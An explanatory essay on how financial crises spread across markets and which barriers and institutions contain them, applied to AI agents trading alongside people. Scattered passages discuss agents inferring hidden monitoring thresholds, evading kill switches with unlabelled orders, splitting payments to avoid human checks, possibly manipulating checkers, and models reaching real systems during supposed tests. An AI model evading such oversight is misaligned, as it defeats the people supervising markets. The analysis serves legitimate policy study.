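Cross-border holdings of government bonds spread losses from Greece to Cyprus. In March 2012, private investors accepted a loss of more than half the face value of their Greek government bonds. Banks in Cyprus lost over €4 billion on these bonds, more than a fifth of the country's annual output, and a year later Cyprus needed a rescue as well.

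During the euro crisis, a government's borrowing costs depended on more than the size of its debt. At the end of 2011, Britain's government owed more relative to output than Spain's, yet it could borrow for ten years at about 2% while Spain paid more than 5%. The economist Paul De Grauwe argues that such differences arose because Britain's central bank could always create pounds to repay British debt. Interest rates in the euro area fell substantially after the European Central Bank promised in 2012 to buy the bonds of threatened governments if necessary. Investors also doubted Spain's growth and the health of its banks, but if those had been the only problems, the promise probably wouldn't have lowered rates so much.

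### Interstate banking in the United States

Until the late 1970s, American states generally didn't let banks from other states own banks within their borders. Maine began to allow this in 1978, other states followed during the 1980s, and a 1994 federal law removed most of the remaining barriers. Many banks became part of holding companies that owned banks in several states.

In theory, the joining of banks into multistate groups could have made state economies either more or less stable. Suppose a state has a single bank, with $10 million of capital and $100 million of loans, and the bank must keep $1 of capital for every $10 it lends. If it loses $3 million, it has to cut lending by $30 million. If the bank instead belongs to a group of ten such banks in ten states, the group can spread the cut evenly, so each state loses only $3 million of loans.

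Banking integration across states helps when the first shock hits lenders, but it hurts when the shock hits borrowers. If a state's companies are in trouble and their property is no longer good security for loans, a healthy local bank may keep lending to them on easier terms because it has few other borrowers. A banking group that operates in several states can move the money to another state where prospects are better, which makes the local downturn worse.

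In the United States, the helpful effects of bank integration outweighed the harmful ones. Morgan, Rime and Strahan (2004), in *Bank Integration and State Business Cycles*, found that a state's growth fluctuated less from year to year as its banks became more closely linked, through holding companies, with banks in other states. Growth in linked states also rose and fell more closely together.

A country's growth can become more volatile even as each state's growth becomes steadier. Suppose ten equal states have growth rates that typically vary by 3 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. Their combined growth then varies by about 1.8 points. If integration lowers each state's variation to 2.5 points but raises the correlation to 0.6, combined growth varies by 2 points. These numbers are again invented, and the real effect could go either way.

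Unlike the Asian countries, American states also had the advantage of sharing a currency, a central bank and federal deposit insurance before the banks merged. The financial links were different too, because a parent company can't abandon a bank it owns as easily as a foreign lender can refuse to renew a loan.

The same kind of integration worked less well between countries. Morgan and Strahan compared the American results with the spread of foreign banks around the world in the 1990s in *Foreign Bank Entry and Business Volatility*. Greater foreign ownership of banks was either unrelated to fluctuations in companies' investment or associated with larger ones. Ownership links alone therefore probably don't explain the American success.

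### Evidence from many countries

Five cases can't show how often integration leads to a crisis, especially since four of them are famous because they went wrong, so larger samples help. *The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1999) studied countries that had banking crises, currency crises or both. It found that financial liberalisation (the removal of controls on banks and financial markets) often came before a banking crisis. Banking problems typically came before a currency crisis, which then made the banking problems worse.

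Their earlier figures, which the World Bank quotes, cover 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. A currency crisis followed within three years of 56% of banking crises, while a banking crisis followed within three years of only 12% of currency crises. The gap is partly because currency crises were much more common, so one was more likely to follow any event. Liberalisation often came before a crisis, but this is weak evidence against it because so many countries liberalised in those years, including many that had no crisis soon afterwards.

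Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache compared crisis years with calm ones in 53 countries between 1980 and 1995. According to the World Bank's summary, banking crises were significantly more likely after liberalisation. The added risk was smaller in countries with less corruption, better enforcement of contracts and a more capable civil service.

Kose, Prasad, Rogoff and Wei reached a similar conclusion about opening a country to foreign capital. They argue that the main benefits are indirect, such as better banks and more disciplined governments, and that these outweigh the risks only once a country has reached a certain level of financial and institutional development. In 2011, Kose, Prasad and Taylor estimated these thresholds. They found that the balance of benefits and risks improves markedly above them, and that the thresholds are lower for direct investment and shares than for debt. This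 fits the Asian figures, which show that direct investment remained while banks withdrew their loans.

Financial depth, roughly the amount of credit in an economy compared with its output, can be a misleading measure of development. In Malaysia, credit to the private sector doubled from 71% of annual output in 1990 to 142% in 1996. Malaysia looked more developed each year on this measure, but much of the new credit came from a lending boom that made its banks more fragile. The quality of courts and supervisors is harder to measure, but a boom is less likely to inflate it.

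### What carries over to AI agents

Short-term claims are the most useful part of the comparison. In 1997, the warning sign was the ratio of debt due within a year to reserves. For a firm that holds money for AI agents, the relevant period could be an hour. Suppose a payment company holds £100 million that agents can withdraw at any moment, but keeps only £60 million in cash and has lent out the rest until next month. Its annual accounts may look excellent, but its ratio of claims due within the hour to cash is 167%, worse than the East Asian average before the crash. If the agents' owners had instead bought shares in the company, they could sell those shares to one another but couldn't withdraw its cash.

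Opening markets before supervisors are ready is also a risk with AI agents. Lending through the Bangkok facility grew about sixfold in three years, and AI agents could spread through finance at least as fast. Financial firms have so far been more cautious than Thailand was, but supervisors did not require the American banks to block outside agents, so those blocks may not last.

The lack of a lender of last resort matters most if agents get their own currency. Tomašev and colleagues consider such a currency as a way to separate agents from the human economy. No existing central bank could create it in a panic, just as South Korea's central bank could not create dollars. Agents that pay in pounds avoid this problem, but the company that runs them may not be a bank and may have no right to borrow from the Bank of England.

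The biggest difference in the agents' favour is that a domestic agent economy has a single legal system. Radelet and Sachs note that bankruptcy procedures often don't work when borrowers and lenders live in different countries, so each lender tries to withdraw its money before the others do. If a British owner's agent fails to pay a British hotel, both the owner and the hotel are under British law, and a court can stop creditors from racing to collect. In this respect a domestic agent economy is more like Maine than Thailand. The advantage disappears if the owner is abroad or can't be identified.

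Speed is the biggest difference limiting how well these cases apply to markets shared by AI agents and people. Almost four months passed between the fall of the baht and the forced devaluation of the won, and more than a year between the first frozen funds in Paris and the failure of Lehman Brothers. Governments wasted much of that time, but they could still negotiate loans and guarantees once they understood what was happening. If agents moved the same sums in an afternoon, only arrangements made beforehand would help. Annual data on ten or 53 countries are also of little use for studying what happens within an hour.

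People can also change or copy AI agents in ways that have no historical counterpart. France did not overcome its fear of devaluation until 1936, but a developer can rewrite the instructions of thousands of agents overnight, which could help or do harm.

Copying might even help with the problem of the ten lenders. If all ten use copies of the same agent, and the copies know this, each can reason that the others will probably make the same decision and that lending is therefore safe. Experiments on bank runs offer only limited support for this, because most of Fu and colleagues' simulated banks failed even though all the depositors in each bank were based on the same model.

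## Barriers between AI-run and human-run markets

Barriers against a fast crisis have to be in place before it starts. Some slow trading, others limit how much money can move, and a separate currency for AI agents would keep their markets partly isolated from human-run ones. Each has drawbacks, and traders can partly evade all of them.

| Barrier | What it limits | When it acts | Main cost | Main way round it |
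|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Trading time | After a large price move | Owners can't sell during the halt | Selling before the halt |
| Kill switch | One agent, or all agents on one model | After somebody judges it faulty | Useful trades stop too | Orders that don't reveal the model |
| Batch auction | The reward for being slightly faster | All the time | A short wait | Trading on another exchange |
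| Exposure limit | The loss from one failure | Before a loan or trade | Refused business | Splitting one risk among several firms |
| Transaction charge | Frequent trading | On every trade | More expensive trading for everyone | Trading abroad |
| Capital controls | Money crossing a border | On entry or exit | More expensive finance | Relabelling the money |
| Agent currency | Conversion into ordinary money | At the exchange office | Delays for useful payments | Private exchange |

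### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker pauses trading automatically when prices move too far, so that buyers have time to arrive. A five-second pause seems to have worked this way in 2010. But traders who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it.

China's market regulator introduced a circuit breaker for the whole share market at the start of January 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, trading ended for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5% and then reached the 7% limit seven minutes after the pause ended, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). On Thursday the market closed for the day half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock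 rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

Investors had other reasons to sell that week. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and a survey of manufacturers had shown weak results. The thresholds were also very low for such a volatile market. The Bank of Finland bulletin *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (BOFIT, 2016) says that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. It adds that the threat of a halt may have made investors trade sooner.

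Chen and his co-authors show that a rule halting trading when prices fall to a threshold can make them more likely to reach it, even if every trader is well informed. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the paper's model, optimists borrow money to buy shares from pessimists. An optimist who can't sell during a halt might be unable to repay the loan, so optimists borrow less as the price approaches the threshold. By the time trading halts, the price reflects only the pessimists' view, however little money they have. Prices therefore also swing more than they would without the rule. A regulator who sets the threshold using price records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often trading will halt.

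In the model, a tighter threshold makes very large daily price swings less likely but medium-sized ones more likely, so the model does not imply that every circuit breaker is harmful. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found support for the magnet effect in market data but concluded that circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall. Researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred in China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

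The distance between a circuit breaker's thresholds probably matters. China's were two percentage points apart. In October 1997, an American circuit breaker stopped trading for half an hour after a fall of about 4.5%, and prices reached the next threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed. The American rule now halts trading for 15 minutes at falls of 7% and 13%, and closes the market at 20%. Prices reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second.

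AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost an investor 3% on average, while selling now would cost 0.5%. Selling now is then the better choice if the chance of a closure is above one in six. People estimate that chance differently, so they would decide to sell at different times, but a thousand agents running on the same model might all estimate it at 17% in the same second and try to sell at once.

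One remedy is to change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, finds that a halt based on volatility instead of price weakens the pull towards the threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes staged responses for markets where agents trade with one another. The market would first charge unusually active agents more or limit how many requests they can send, and would pause all non-essential activity only in an emergency. Possible warning signs include a sudden rise in transactions between agents and one group taking over a scarce resource. Gradual responses give agents less reason to rush than a single threshold beyond which nobody can sell.

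The same proposal would hide details of the monitoring system from agents so that they can't exploit it. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, but agents could learn roughly where the thresholds are from past halts. The agents' owners would also find it harder to plan for a halt without knowing what would trigger one.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a particular agent or program while the rest of the market continues. Hall said in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human supervisors with a kill switch, and that the manager who chose the algorithm remains responsible for what it does. A firm can use a kill switch fairly easily because it knows which programs it runs.

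In June 2026 the Bank of England's Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* notes that a parliamentary committee had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January for their "wait-and-see approach" to AI. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

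Stopping all trading does not require knowing who sent which order, but it also locks out everyone whose agents work properly. Stopping only the faulty model requires identifying its orders, and Breeden's speech does not explain how. In a crash like that of 2010, a supervisor might have only about two minutes to do it.

Labelling orders is the quickest way to create a barrier between AI-run and human-run markets. British and EU rules already require trading firms to record which algorithm decided on or executed an order. But each firm chooses its own codes, so the codes don't show when two firms' algorithms rely on the same language model. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity tied to a legally verified owner. If a register of these identities also listed the model behind each agent, an exchange could block every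 agent on a faulty model with one command.

Such a register would have to be accurate at the moment of the crash, but a firm might switch models overnight or combine three of them in one agent. Labeling an order doesn't help if a person enters the order on a model's advice. Since most firms in the Bank of England's survey use agents to support human decisions, a faulty model could cause a large wave of sales that count as human.

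A supervisor could instead look for suspicious patterns in trading. Suppose a faulty model sends 5% of all orders, and a detection program blocks 90% of these but also 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it blocks 450 faulty ones and 190 sound ones. If the faulty model sends only 0.5% of orders, the program blocks 45 faulty ones and 199 sound ones. A smaller share of the blocked orders is therefore faulty early on, when the model is sending few orders and stopping it would do the most good.

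The company that provides the model could also switch it off quickly, but that would stop everything else customers use it for, such as answering the phone or ordering flour. A shutdown would not stop copies that firms run on their own computers. By Breeden's figures, models that anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so many trading firms could run a capable model that nobody else can switch off.

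Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create new risks. Suppose an agent buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell futures worth the same amount to protect its owner against a fall. If the kill switch stops the agent between the two trades, the owner is left with £10 million of unprotected shares in a falling market. The agent may also have passed parts of its task to other agents, which continue without it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track delegated work and have a safe way to restart it if the alarm was false.

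### Batch auctions

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Traders can therefore profit from being a few thousandths of a second faster than their rivals, even without better information. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes collecting orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at a single price.

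One study compared the prices of the E-mini future and a fund that tracks the same share index, using data from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved together almost perfectly from minute to minute but hardly at all from one millisecond to the next. When one moved first, a fast trader could buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive. Such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed the same. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that firms were spending more and more to compete for profits that didn't grow. It gives the example of a $300 million cable that cut the time for a message between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

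Ordinary investors pay for this race through market makers' prices. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news, which makes one firm's offer to sell too cheap. That firm tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy at the old price. All ten messages are equally likely to arrive first, so the firm loses nine times out of ten, and it charges everybody a little more to cover these losses.

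With an auction every tenth of a second, the firm can usually cancel its old quote before the next auction. If its rivals are a ten-thousandth of a second faster, their speed matters only when the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, the nine rivals have to compete on price, which pushes it towards the new value and reduces the firm's loss.

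NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, which uses later data from London, reports about 71,000 of these races a day in FTSE 350 shares, making up around a fifth of trading volume. The average race lasted 79 millionths of a second and earned the winner about £2. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets.

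The benefit of batch auctions for stability is less certain. In a letter to American regulators, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued that they would give markets more depth and so make small flash crashes less likely. But auctions don't create buyers, so in the 2010 crash, holding one every tenth of a second would only have divided the sellers' excess of futures contracts into batches of about four. Auctions that frequent also wouldn't slow down an agent that needs several seconds to decide.

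Longer auctions could help in markets such as courier services, where prices can swing back and forth if agents all react to the last hour's price. If each agent instead stated in advance how much cheaper the rival firm would have to be for it to switch, an hourly auction could take all the switching into account when setting both firms' prices. Customers would have to wait up to an hour to book, so some would go to a firm that sells immediately. An exchange that introduces batch auctions when its rivals don't takes a similar risk, because traders who profit from speed can move to those rivals.

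### Exposure limits and transaction charges

An exposure limit restricts how much a firm can lose if another firm fails. International standards, for example, generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of the bank's core capital. The limit applies before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a crisis in time. However, the bank loses some good business with customers who need larger loans.

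Limits on each borrower don't protect a bank against several borrowers failing together. Suppose a bank with £100 million of capital lends £20 million to each of ten companies whose agents run on the same model. Every loan is within the limit. But if the model fails, all ten companies default and the bank recovers only half of the £200 million it lent, then it loses all of its capital. Banks must already add together their loans to borrowers that depend on one another economically, but they may not know that these ten share a model.

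Payment limits have the same weakness. If a bank lets each customer's agent transfer at most £500 a day, a stolen or faulty agent can't empty an account at once. But a million agents, each within its limit, can still transfer £500 million in a day. Preventing that requires a limit on total transfers, which means some customers have to wait through no fault of their own.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on dealings between agents, because agents that pay almost nothing per message may flood others with offers and requests. They warn that such taxes also have risks and downsides.

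A charge on each trade mostly affects those who trade often. At 0.01%, an agent that trades its entire capital a hundred times a day pays 1% of it daily, while a pension fund that buys a share and sells it ten years later pays 0.02% in total. But an agent that expects a 5% fall will sell anyway, even if the charge is a hundred times as high. A market maker who earns 0.02% on each purchase and resale would pay all of it in charges, so the charge may drive away the traders who buy first when others sell.

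Traders can avoid a charge by trading where it doesn't apply. Sweden doubled its combined tax on buying and selling shares to 2% in 1986. The economist Steven Umlauf calculated that 60% of trading in the eleven most active Swedish share classes then moved to London. An agent that compares exchanges before every order could move its trades with much less effort than a Swedish broker could in 1986.

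### Capital controls in Chile and Malaysia

Capital controls are taxes or limits on money moving across a country's border. From 1991 to 1998, Chile used a rule that discouraged short-term foreign investment without forbidding it. For most of that time, investors who brought in certain kinds of foreign money had to leave 30% of it at the central bank for a year without interest, even if they took the rest out sooner.

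Suppose an investor brings in $100 when the interest rate is 6%. The $30 at the central bank would have earned $1.80 in a year, and the investor can use only the other $70. The cost is therefore 1.8 / 70, or about 2.6% of the usable money. This cost is the same however long the investor stays, so it weighs much more on short visits:

| Length of stay | Cost as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| One month | 31% |
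| Three months | 10% |
| One year | 2.6% |
| Five years | 0.5% |

If Chilean investments pay four percentage points more than American ones, an investor has to keep money in Chile for nearly eight months to break even.

The rule seems to have changed the kind of money that came in more than the amount. José De Gregorio, Sebastian Edwards and Rodrigo Valdés found that it shifted borrowing towards longer terms, but had little effect on interest rates and no significant effect on the exchange rate. Some of that shift may have been relabelling, because investors disguised short-term loans as trade credit or direct investment, and the authorities had to extend the rule several times to cover new channels. Kristin Forbes found that smaller listed companies had more trouble financing their investments while the rule was in force. When money began to leave in 1998, the rule did not help, and Chile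 cut the share to 10% and then to zero to attract foreign money again.

On 1 September 1998 Malaysia restricted money leaving the country by ordering foreign investors to keep the proceeds of share sales there for a year. It also stopped trading of its currency abroad and then fixed the exchange rate, which allowed it to lower interest rates without weakening the currency. In February 1999 it replaced the one-year rule with a tax that was lower for money that stayed longer.

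Economists still disagree about whether Malaysia's capital controls worked. Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik found that Malaysia recovered faster than South Korea and Thailand did after turning to the International Monetary Fund, with smaller losses of jobs and wages. The comparison depends on timing, because Malaysia acted about a year after Thailand. Rudiger Dornbusch argued that the panic in Asia was already over by September 1998 and that interest rates were falling across the region. Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton found that the controls mainly benefited companies with strong ties to the prime minister.

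A rule like Chile's could discourage agents from constantly moving deposits to get slightly better interest rates. If a bank had to hold 30% of each incoming transfer for one day without interest, the cost at a 6% annual rate would be 0.007% of the other 70%. An agent that moved money for a single day to earn an annual rate one percentage point higher would gain less than half of that. But a person who moves savings once a year would hardly notice the cost. As in Chile, however, a rule on incoming money wouldn't stop depositors from withdrawing the remaining 70% in a panic.

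A control on taking money out, like Malaysia's, can stop a panic, but it also makes people wary of investing again. AI agents would watch for any hint that the government was planning a control and might withdraw their money at the first sign. Malaysia's government prevented such an early exit by imposing its control without notice.

### A separate currency for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, considers a currency that agents would use to pay one another for computing time or data. A regulated exchange, possibly supervised by people, would convert it into ordinary money. Problems in the agent economy could spread to the human economy mainly through this exchange.

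Suppose agents hold 100 million tokens, and the exchange office buys them back for £1 each, up to £2 million a day. A crash in the agents' markets then makes owners want to convert 60 million tokens. Without the daily limit, the exchange office would have to pay out £60 million at once, and might have to sell its investments in a hurry. With the limit, the conversions take 30 days, which gives people time to find the fault.

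Some owners at the back of the queue will sell their tokens privately for 70 pence rather than wait, and a hotel that accepted tokens as payment then has to value its own tokens at less. Others will borrow pounds against their tokens, and if the tokens fall further, the lenders lose money too. The exchange office could let the price of tokens change freely instead of promising £1. It would then never run out of pounds, but the owners' losses would be immediate.

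A complete separation would prevent all this, but Tomašev and colleagues say that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Anything that lets agents do something valuable in the human economy can also let harm into it. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem.

A small invented model shows how much leakage two economies can stand. Suppose a fall in the agents' markets has a loop gain of 0.8, and a fall in human markets has one of 0.4, so each economy is stable by itself. Let every 1% fall in either economy directly cause a fall of p% in the other. If a 1% shock hits the agents' markets, the total falls x (agents) and y (people) are

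x = 1 + 0.8x + py

y = 0.4y + px

| Link p | Total fall in the agents' markets | Total fall in human markets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% |

When the link between the two economies is above about 0.35, the falls have no limit, even though each economy would be stable on its own. This is because losses that cross the border cause further losses there, and some of these come back. A partial barrier can therefore help a lot. Halving the link from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the fall in human markets from 10% to about 1.5%. Stopping only the losses that travel back from people to agents would reduce it to 2.5%.

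Nobody has measured p for a real agent economy, and its value would change over time. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends on the share of economic activity that goes through the agents' markets. A daily limit on conversions that is generous today would be far too small if agents' trade with people grew a hundredfold, and businesses would press the government to raise it.

Human checks at the border have a similar problem. If one person needs two minutes to check a payment, checking a million payments a day requires more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. An exchange office that checks only payments above £10,000 needs far fewer people, but an agent can avoid the check by splitting a large payment into several of £9,900. Tomašev and colleagues add that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

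Barriers can also fail if someone sets them up wrongly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had reached real organisations' systems during supposedly simulated tests, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An operator of an agent currency could similarly connect a test market to the live exchange office by mistake, and agents that believed the money was pretend might then spend real pounds carelessly.

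## Institutions that manage interdependence

Because barriers can be bypassed and also block useful trade, many economists place more importance on the institutions around an open market. They argue that people can safely depend on one another if institutions supply reliable information, enforce promises and stop panics. The argument was first made about states and banks, and it needs some changes to apply to AI agents.

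### Cooperation without a ruler

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that states would keep their shared rules and organisations even as American power declined, though many scholars expected cooperation to decay. No world government can force a state to keep an agreement, but these rules and organisations make cooperation easier. With them, states can see whether others keep their word, don't have to negotiate every deal from scratch, and know that cheating on one agreement will make others trust them less in the next.

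The value of information is easy to show with invented numbers. A firm earns £10 a day by dealing honestly with another firm's agents. It could earn £20 a day by delivering slightly less computing time than it promised, until the other side notices and stops trading for good. If money a day later is worth 90% as much, honesty is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = £100. With a daily chance q that the other side notices, cheating is worth

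20 / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

That is £138 at q = 5%, so the firm cheats, but only £71 at q = 20%, so the firm stays honest even though it is just as greedy.

Keohane tested his theory on the oil market. In 1979, after the revolution in Iran, importing countries and their oil companies rushed to build up their stocks, which helped to double the price. When Iraq and Iran went to war in 1980, the International Energy Agency, an organization of importing countries, urged its members to use their stocks and stay out of the market, and there was no comparable rush to buy. Keohane gives the agency only modest credit, since stocks were also much fuller in 1980.

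Banks failed to coordinate in March 2021, when the investment firm Archegos couldn't pay what it owed them. Each bank knew its own dealings with Archegos but not the total across all the banks. They discussed selling its shares slowly together, but nothing bound them to do so, and some sold at once. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion (Danielsson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides).

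Keohane's mechanism needs parties that expect to meet again and can recognise each other. States remain recognisable after breaking a treaty, but an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one the same day.

### Emergency lending

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued in *Lombard Street* (1873) that a central bank should stop a panic by lending freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone who offers security that would be good in normal times. The Bank of England had done roughly this in 1866. It let the lender Overend, Gurney and Company fail, then lent about £4 million to others in a single day.

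Take again a bank whose loans pay 1.5 if it holds them to the end but only 0.8 if it sells them early. Without help, a run succeeds once more than 57% of depositors leave. Now let the central bank lend to it, and let R be the repayment on each 1 borrowed. The bank sells nothing, and if a share f leaves, each depositor who waits gets

(1.5 − Rf) / (1 − f)

Waiting is worth more than 1 whatever the other depositors do, as long as the interest rate is below 50%. Nobody then has a reason to run, so the central bank may not have to lend much. But if the bank's loans will really pay only 0.9, waiting is worth less than 1 at any interest rate. Lending to that bank only lets the quickest depositors withdraw in full at everyone else's expense, which is why Bagehot insisted on good security.

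Central banks struggle to value a bank's collateral in time to lend against it during a run. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had pledged assets worth only about $5 billion to the Federal Reserve, and a few months later its depositors asked for more than $40 billion in one day. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed that banks pledge enough collateral in advance to cover all their deposits and other short-term debts. This would work much better in a run by AI agents than valuing collateral after the run has started.

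Brunnermeier and Landau (2026), in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction*, distinguish robust systems, which withstand a shock, from resilient ones, which bend and then recover. They argue that the damage from a crisis depends less on the first disturbance than on the response. If so, emergency lending has an advantage over any barrier designed for a particular fault, because it can help even when nobody foresaw what went wrong. However, it has to exist beforehand, and its costs are easier to see than its benefits. Brunnermeier and Landau write that resilience, unlike efficiency, has no "natural constituency."

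### Dollars for foreign central banks in 2008

A swap line lets one central bank borrow another's currency. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, gave the Federal Reserve euros in return for dollars. They agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate, and the ECB paid the Fed interest. The ECB then lent the dollars to European banks against collateral. If one of those banks failed, the ECB bore the loss, so the Fed didn't have to assess whether hundreds of foreign banks could repay.

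The Fed opened the first dollar swap lines of the financial crisis in December 2007, with $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. After Lehman Brothers failed, it extended the lines to fourteen central banks and removed the limits for four of them. The amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008, more than a quarter of the Fed's assets, and the central banks repaid all of it.

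The day after the Fed announced a $30 billion swap line for South Korea, the won rose by about 14% against the dollar and Korean shares by about 12%. The Fed had also cut interest rates, so these gains can't all be attributed to the line. Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis later found cleaner evidence from November 2011, when the Fed made its swap lines cheaper. The extra cost of borrowing dollars through currency markets fell for currencies with a line, compared with others, because a bank has no reason to pay much more in the market than its own central bank would charge. South Korea eventually drew about $16 billion, while Brazil and Singapore never used their lines, which were the same size.

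The Fed also chose which countries to help. It turned Iceland down, and Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that it chose emerging economies where American banks had a lot at stake. Brunnermeier and Landau call the swap lines essential to stabilising markets in 2008 but fear that governments will use them as a political weapon. They cite the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's argument that a stable world economy needs at least one country willing to keep its markets open and lend in a crisis, and they see no such country today.

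### The ECB's promise of 2012

From 2010 to early 2012, the ECB bought about €220 billion of bonds issued by threatened euro-area governments. It limited the purchases, and investors kept selling. By late July 2012, Spain had to pay about 7.6% to borrow for ten years. On 26 July, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September, it offered to buy, with no preset limit, bonds maturing within three years and issued by governments that accepted a European rescue programme and its conditions.

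Spain's ten-year government bond yield fell to a little over 5% by the end of 2012. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated that the European Central Bank's announcements of its Outright Monetary Transactions programme lowered Spanish and Italian two-year yields by about two percentage points. The bank has never bought a bond under the programme.

An invented example shows how an unused promise can do this. A government has to renew €100 billion of debt and can afford €6 billion of interest a year. Investors want an average return of 2%. If they trust the government, they charge 2%. If they fear a one in ten chance of losing half their money, they have to charge 7.8%, because

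0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.02

The government can't afford that, so investors' fear brings about what they feared. Suppose a central bank then promises to buy any amount of the bonds at a price that implies a 4% rate. Investors now know that the government can always borrow at a rate it can pay, so they stop being afraid and the market rate drops below 4%. Nobody then wants to sell to the central bank. If the central bank promised to buy only €20 billion, investors might instead race to sell first.

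Whoever makes the promise must also be able to keep it to the end. Britain had promised to hold the pound's value against the German mark, but it could do so only by raising interest rates and spending its limited reserves of foreign currency. It gave up in September 1992 after a day of heavy selling. The ECB, by contrast, can create euros without limit.

For AI agents, a central bank's promise to lend is credible only if the bank can act quickly. Danielsson argues that official help works at human speed, so a private AI that expects no timely help is more likely to run. If the central bank takes a day to lend and a run takes an hour, the promise won't affect any agent's decision.

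### How rescues encourage risk-taking

Suppose a bank has £10 million of its owners' money and £90 million from lenders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining £20 million or losing £40 million, which loses £10 million on average. The owners can lose only their £10 million, so they gain £5 million on average. Lenders would normally refuse to finance the gamble or charge much more interest. If they expect a public rescue, they lend at the usual rate, and the public loses £15 million on average.

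Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter measured this effect among German banks from 1995 to 2006. Regional politics influenced which banks could expect a rescue but not how risky their business was, so the researchers could separate cause from effect. An increase of two standard deviations in the expectation of rescue raised a bank's chance of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

The ECB's promise also had a side effect. Viral Acharya and colleagues found that banks whose bond holdings gained value in 2012 lent more, but much of the new credit went at low interest rates to weak existing customers, which did not increase investment or hiring.

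Two remedies are Bagehot's high interest rate and making the owners lose their money before the public does. Neither works well if whole markets come to rely on support. Brunnermeier and Landau point to autumn 2025, when strains in money markets led the Fed to stop shrinking its bond holdings earlier than planned. The Bank of England also warns that rising public debts are reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, which may leave them less to spend on the next rescue.

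Developers could unintentionally make the problem worse by training agents on market records since 2008. Those records include many crashes that ended in official support, so an agent might learn to buy risky assets as if support will always come.

### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that even good institutions can't make every degree of integration acceptable. In *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), he claims that a country can't fully have deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy at the same time. Deep integration means removing every cost of trading across borders, including costs caused by differences in national laws. Governments that pursue it can either adopt the rules that suit global markets, even if voters object, or hand decisions to democratic institutions above the nation. If they want to keep national democracy, they have to accept some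 cross-border trading costs.

Greece faced this choice in 2015. In late June the ECB stopped increasing emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms for a new rescue. Eight days later the government accepted similar terms to stay in the euro. The ECB could stop the panic, which gave it great power over an elected government. But voters in the lending countries also had a claim to be heard, so this was also a conflict between democracies.

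The trilemma constrains countries most when they pursue its goals in full, and most countries settle for some of each. Suppose the British Parliament required owners to approve every agent payment above £1,000, while other countries didn't. Britain could enforce the rule on British bank accounts wherever the agent ran, though not on every agent in the world. Trading is harder to regulate this way because an owner can move it to an exchange abroad.

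### Private AI and human supervisors

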